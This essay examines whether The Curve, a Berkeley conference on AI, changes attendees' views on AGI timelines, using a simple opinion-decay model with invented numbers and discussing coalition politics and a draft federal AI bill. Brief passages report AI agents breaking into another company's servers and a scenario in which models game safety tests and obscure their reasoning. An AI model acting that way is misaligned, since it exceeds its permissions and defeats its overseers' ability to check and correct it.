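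A balanced briefing would be the most useful thing to copy. The joint statement by Kokotajlo, Kapoor and their co-authors already partly serves as one, because people from both camps approved every line. A longer version could describe what AI agents did in the Hugging Face break-in, how often they fail at ordinary office work and how each camp interprets the evidence. Newcomers would then hear the best skeptical arguments even if they spent the weekend among people who were sure AGI was close.

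It probably wouldn't shift forecasts by 39 points, though. The Republicans' worries about taxes and crime were about facts that someone could look up. A briefing before the conference could settle similar disputes about AI, such as how much code AI writes today or what the MIT study of company pilots found. But the institute's 22 participants had eight weeks to check such facts, and they still disagreed, mostly about how fast the world changes and how far to trust a long argument about the future.

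## Whether a yearly weekend can change opinion in the Bay Area

The Curve lasts two and a half days, and its guests spend the rest of the year with colleagues who could reverse any change of mind. Nobody has followed attendees for a year to see what lasts, and the Harvard audience that heard Nate Soares answered its second survey only about an hour after its first. A simple model can't replace such a follow-up, but it shows what lasting change depends on.

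### How fast a new opinion could fade

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a group whose members repeatedly average their opinions with those of the people around them. The example below simplifies this kind of model and uses invented numbers.

Suppose a safety researcher and her colleagues all think there is an 80 percent chance of AGI by 2030. A weekend of good skeptical arguments lowers her estimate to 60 percent. Each month after that, she closes a fixed fraction f of the remaining gap between her estimate and her colleagues'. After n months, 20 × (1 − f)ⁿ points of her original 20-point shift remain.

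| Monthly return to colleagues' view | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.0 points | 10.2 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 19.0 points | 17.1 | 14.7 | 10.8 |

If a conference's effect on opinion fades by 20 percent a month, about 7 percent of it is left by the next year's conference, compared with about 54 percent if it fades by 5 percent a month. We don't know whether either rate is close to the real one for AI researchers.

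Going back every October helps much more if opinions fade slowly. If the skeptics move her 20 points each time, at the 5 percent rate she eventually arrives at each conference 23.5 points below her colleagues. At the 20 percent rate, she arrives only 1.5 points below them.

Smaller, more frequent meetings would produce a steadier effect. At the 20 percent rate, twelve monthly meetings that each moved her a twelfth as far would keep her 7 to 8 points below her colleagues all year. With one big conference, the gap would shrink from more than 21 points in October to 1.5 the following autumn, which is a problem if her laboratory makes an important decision in August. Small meetings can also be cheap. Dony Christie, who organised the San Francisco picnic, told Marketplace he hoped people at the labs could "just meet at a park in between them and work out a deal". That is unlikely to happen at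 a picnic, but he could easily hold one every month.

The example also assumes that her colleagues never change their minds, though in DeGroot's own model they do. If ten teammates give one another's opinions equal weight, one member's 20-point shift eventually becomes a 2-point shift for all ten. If three of them attend and each moves down 20 points, the team ends up 6 points lower. A laboratory that wants its staff to learn from skeptics should therefore send several people from one team.

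Published records can change the views of colleagues who didn't attend. If a document lowers the whole team's estimate by five points, the researcher will still end up five points lower after she drifts back to their view, however quickly that happens. The joint statement by Kokotajlo, Kapoor and their co-authors could have this effect, because anyone can read it and check who signed. Her colleagues learn what she heard under the Chatham House Rule mainly through her retelling, without the speaker's name.

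Facts probably last longer than impressions because guests can repeat them to other people. People often reassure one another about automation by saying that there are more bank tellers now than in 1980, when cash machines arrived. At the 2025 edition, Pariser heard Mike Kubzansky, who runs the philanthropic Omidyar Network, point out that this was true only until 2008, after which mobile banking arrived and the number of tellers collapsed. A guest who repeats this at work might change her colleagues' minds, but she would have little to pass on if she had only come home more worried about jobs.

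Permanent disagreement at work could change the researcher's opinion more than any conference. If four of her five close colleagues put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 80 percent and the fifth puts it at 20, their average is 68 percent instead of 80, and she will drift towards 68. But the lone skeptic is also surrounded by people at 80 percent, and may not stay a skeptic for long. A laboratory that wanted lasting disagreement would have to hire several skeptics and let them work together.

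### Opinion at the October 2026 edition

Most of the people Pariser spoke with in 2026 expected recursive self-improvement to begin within three to six months. The panel scenario they found believable had no dramatic moment when people handed over control. Instead, models would learn to recognise and game safety tests, their reasoning would become harder to inspect, and human reviewers would "stop saying no". One lab employee compared the situation to December 2019, when most people still saw Covid as somebody else's problem, and others made similar comparisons.

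Helen Toner's forecast shows how far the range of opinion had moved. She predicted a "minimum viable superintelligence" in five to ten years, which she summed up as "Soon" but which counted as long at this conference. "Long timelines aren't what they used to be," she said. She still thought AI might stay jagged and keep struggling to braid a child's hair or teach someone a partner dance, but she wondered whether such gaps mattered much. A system with them could still be far better than people at many things and could delegate work to copies of itself. She thought building such a system required no extraordinary breakthrough.

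Toner doesn't necessarily disagree with the people who said three to six months, because they were talking about when AI starts to improve itself, and she was talking about when a certain kind of system exists. Someone who expects self-improvement to be slow at first could hold both views.

Newton heard speakers suggest limits on AI's intelligence without explaining how the limits would work, so he listed some possibilities himself. Governments or companies could restrict the use of the best models for AI research, limit the computing power a system gets or the number of copies it can run, or stop laboratories from deploying models above a certain level of ability. He noted that no single laboratory or country could impose these limits, that the means of enforcing them don't exist yet, and that the US government opposes them.

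Newton's report is good evidence that speakers at The Curve raised the idea of limiting AI's intelligence, but weaker evidence that most people there supported it. "Multiple speakers" could mean three out of more than 88. They also said only that people may want a limit, which someone could accept without wanting one now. And Newton acknowledged that a limit would matter only if superintelligence is possible with current kinds of model, so a skeptic could agree to one because she expects it never to apply.

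Alarm was common at the conference but not universal. Zvi Mowshowitz complained about the many guests who still chose "normal technology" when asked what future to expect.

Opinion in the Bay Area as a whole varied even more. At the Cerebral Valley AI Summit in San Francisco, an audience of founders and investors mostly told Newcomer that the industry was in a bubble, likely to deflate the following year or later. They were almost unanimously optimistic about Anthropic's coming stock-market flotation, but the cost of computing power was one of their main worries. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* (2025) quotes Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, who wrote that the vast majority of people at his company did not take extinction risk from AGI seriously, and that probably a majority didn't "really truly think of agi as a serious thing". This was one employee's impression a year before the third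 Curve, and the company may have changed a lot since. But if he was roughly right, the lab employees who attend The Curve are unusual even among their colleagues, and what visitors take for a local consensus may be only the view of people who like to go to such conferences.

### Why the mood changed

The growing alarm between 2025 and 2026 has three plausible explanations. Visitors may have adopted the local view at the conference, everyone may have responded to the same news, or the skeptics may have stopped coming. Each would produce different survey results.

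| Explanation | Opinions on arrival | Change over the weekend | People who weren't there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors pick up the local view | Visitors less alarmed than locals | Visitors move towards locals | Similar people at home change less |
| Everyone responds to the same news | Returning guests already more alarmed than last year | Little | Similar people at home change as much |
| Skeptics stop coming | Returning guests much the same as last year | Little | Former guests who stayed away are more skeptical |

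Nobody has collected these data, but the news best explains what happened in 2026. Newton attributed the new urgency to the Hugging Face incident and to recent posts in which OpenAI and Anthropic described their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) warned that AI capable of fully building its successors might increase the risk that people lose control. Guests could read such posts at home, and many no doubt already had.

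Researchers in San Francisco were also worried long before the third edition. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reported in March 2026 that the mood there turned sombre at any mention of recursive self-improvement, and that some lab staff thought AI might automate their jobs by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, who had recently joined METR, put the chance of fully automated AI research by that point at 10 percent. OpenAI's best model could solve only 8 percent of a set of research and engineering problems that had held up the company's own work. Opinion in the laboratories seems to have changed well before October because of what people saw at work.

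The same article reported that people in Washington were likely to dismiss the idea "with chuckles and Skynet jokes". That was five months after the 2025 Curve, where some policy staff had visibly become alarmed. By October 2026, Mowshowitz was hearing that Congress and some factions in the administration were alarmed. A few dozen policy guests could never have changed opinion in Washington on their own, but it is striking that the wider alarm followed a single break-in rather than the first two editions of the conference.

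Evidence from forecasters who didn't attend is mixed. Between 2025 and 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panels came to expect a larger impact from AI, which fits the idea that everyone was responding to the same news. But Pethokoukis (2026), in *FP! Week In Review #43*, wrote in August that AGI timelines on the forecasting site Metaculus and the betting market Kalshi kept getting longer despite rapid progress. He suspected that forecasters already expected a deliberate slowdown. If he is right, they may have seen the same progress as everyone else and added a prediction about politics. His observation is also weak evidence about the mood in October, because it came before METR's report on the Hugging Face agents and concerned the arrival of AGI rather than the start of self-improvement.

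The guest lists show that the speakers change a great deal from year to year, but they are only weak evidence that skeptics in particular have left. The Golden Gate Institute for AI names 50 guests from the first two editions, including the skeptics Gary Marcus, Sayash Kapoor, Timothy Lee and Nathan Lambert. None of these four is on the 2026 speaker list, but only nine of the 50 are, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the best-known advocate of short timelines, is also missing. If the nine had been drawn at random from the 50, all four skeptics would be missing about 44 percent of the time. Any of them could also have attended without speaking.

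The average rating of AI's importance was slightly lower, perhaps because senior newcomers knew less about AI. If so, the number of skeptics may have risen, but the new ones may have been less experienced at arguing about AI than those who had left. Visitors would then have met more people with doubts, but the opposition they heard would have been less well prepared.

The Curve probably spreads the Bay Area's views on AI to some visitors. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, wrote in Second Thoughts that a visitor to the Bay Area keeps getting the impression that "only here, you get to partake in some hidden conversation", and that this feeling is strongest at The Curve. Another guest told Pariser in 2025 that the event was like "snorting pure San Francisco".

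People who feel they have been let in on a secret have a reason to believe it regardless of whether it is true. That feeling fades when they are away from others who share it, so a belief that depends on it should fade quickly too. A survey six months later might find that visitors remembered the facts they learned but felt much less dread.

### Forming a coalition instead of changing forecasts

Leicht thinks guests have a more useful task than changing one another's forecasts. When he wrote his essay, in the weeks after the 2025 conference, he expected the politics of AI to become uglier before the 2026 midterm elections, with arguments short enough for a 30-second clip from a Senate hearing pushing out more careful ones. Each group at The Curve might then join a larger and cruder movement. Safety advocates would merge into a general campaign for regulation, critics of present harms would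 join a backlash against technology, and optimists would become naive accelerationists.

To prevent this, Leicht wanted the groups to form a coalition around what they share, mainly a belief that AI will matter enormously and could do a lot of good. His main example was the "grand bargain", in which Congress would regulate the most advanced models and override many state AI laws. Few people he met at the conference would have refused the deal, but the two camps distrusted each other. Many had fought on opposite sides over SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill, and each camp wondered whether the other meant what it said or could be tricked into giving up more.

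This is a good argument against judging the conference by its effect on forecasts. Two people who disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive can still write a law together, but not if each expects the other to cheat. A weekend is also better suited to judging an opponent's honesty than to settling when AI will automate research.

Opponents who know each other may also respond better to a crisis. When one company's agents break into another's servers, it surely helps if engineers at the two companies have met and have each other's phone numbers. However, the accounts cited here include no example of a friendship from The Curve helping in July 2026. The law also limits what such friendships can achieve. Newton suggested that an antitrust waiver letting laboratories collaborate on safety might be useful. Without one, even two lab executives who trust each other completely have to be careful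 about agreeing to slow down.

Shakeel Hashim, who edits the newsletter Transformer and moderated the closing talk at The Curve in 2025, was struck by how little the conference resembled the world outside. In Transformer's *We're all behind The Curve* (2025), he wrote that leaving it felt like "coming back from the Moon". Guests were asking whether democracy could survive an AI boom, while the public was asking whether the market could survive an AI crash. The guests had also discussed how to govern space before Elon Musk colonises other planets, and a coming culture war over whether AIs are persons.

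Hashim mostly sided with the guests. He acknowledged that their conversations could sound like science fiction but thought the pace of progress might make many of the scenarios real all too soon. He also told people worried about catastrophic risk to take a crash seriously, because the political damage would make it harder to prepare for anything else. But he complained that hardly anyone outside could hear the guests. That is a problem for Leicht's plan, because a coalition the public isn't listening to has little to offer a politician.

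Outsiders reacted differently in the weeks after the 2025 edition. Jack Clark of Anthropic published his closing talk, about optimism and fear. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, responded that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sriram Krishnan, also at the White House, wrote that AI safety organisations had smart people but lacked humility about their biases, and that this tainted their technical work. Leicht credited Krishnan with lowering the temperature, partly because he also asked for more conversations between people with short timelines and comparative skeptics such as Kapoor. Kapoor and Kokotajlo had just had a three-hour conversation of this kind at The Curve.

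Hashim also opposed the bargain itself. He argued in *A deal not worth making* that supporters of overriding state laws hadn't found even 50 votes in the Senate and would probably need 60 next time, and that every exception added to win over Democrats would lose Republicans. He thought safety advocates who abandoned their allies for such a deal would struggle to find new ones and would confirm the suspicion that they were too close to the industry. He preferred a narrower deal in which federal safety rules for advanced models would replace only the state rules on that subject.

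In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that fell somewhere between the two proposals. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called it the most serious AI safety bill so far. It would make leading developers hire licensed auditors and give the federal AI standards centre $100 million a year. In exchange, it would block for three years state laws on developing AI models, but still allow laws on how people deploy them. Leicht thought the trade was worthwhile because building a federal system to govern AI takes time. Others feared the bill would also override some child-safety laws.

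Safety advocates were divided over the bill, but they weren't going to decide the outcome. House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a victory before the midterms, and Republican leaders were reportedly skeptical. Leicht was right that distrust between camps was an obstacle, but the bill's biggest problem was ordinary rivalry between the two parties, which a friendlier conference could do little about.

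The distance that Hashim described shrank in 2026. Fears that Bay Area circles had discussed for years reached the general public within weeks, after the Hugging Face break-in and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher. The conference didn't cause the public's attention, but it may have helped some guests have proposals ready when the attention came. That would be a benefit even if nobody had changed their forecast.

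### Whether Berkeley is the right place

The strongest reason to hold The Curve in Berkeley is that many of the people whose opinions matter most live nearby. A researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic can attend for an afternoon and sleep at home. Far fewer employees of these companies would fly to Washington or Cambridge, where other organisers have held related events, and those who did would probably be policy staff, who already talk to outsiders all the time.

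But the setting makes visitors more likely than locals to change their views. Suppose 70 locals put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 80 percent and 30 visitors put it at 20 percent, for an average of 62 percent. If everyone is equally open-minded and moves halfway to the average, the locals come down by 9 points and the visitors go up by 21. With equal numbers, each side would move by 15. Judging by this example, whose numbers are also invented, the balance of guests matters more than the city, and a conference in Washington with the same guests would have much the same problem.

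The city matters more after the conference than during it. Visitors go home to people who don't share the local view, so whatever they picked up from the mood may wear off. A Bay Area researcher persuaded by a skeptic returns on Monday to colleagues who may all think the skeptic is wrong. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to change opinion in the Bay Area, because the people the organisers most need to influence spend the least time away from the consensus.

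Visitors do influence locals on subjects the visitors know better. In 2025, people from Washington told Mowshowitz that the government's hostility to AI safety was worse than he knew. In 2026, he became more hopeful because they knew in detail who wanted what. He follows the arguments about AI every day but knew less than they did about Congress. Pariser found the same gap in the 2025 talks by lab employees about society's future, which he thought interesting but "ungrounded in any general sense of social dynamics, politics, or history".

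The organisers could make more use of this by keeping the main conference in Berkeley and taking small groups of lab employees elsewhere during the year. The groups could spend a day in a hospital that has just bought an AI system, or in a state legislature trying to regulate one. The employees would be in the minority there, and they would see how long an institution takes to change, which is a major point in the dispute about timelines. January would be a good month for the first trip because, at the faster rate in the example, about half the effect of the October weekend would already be gone.
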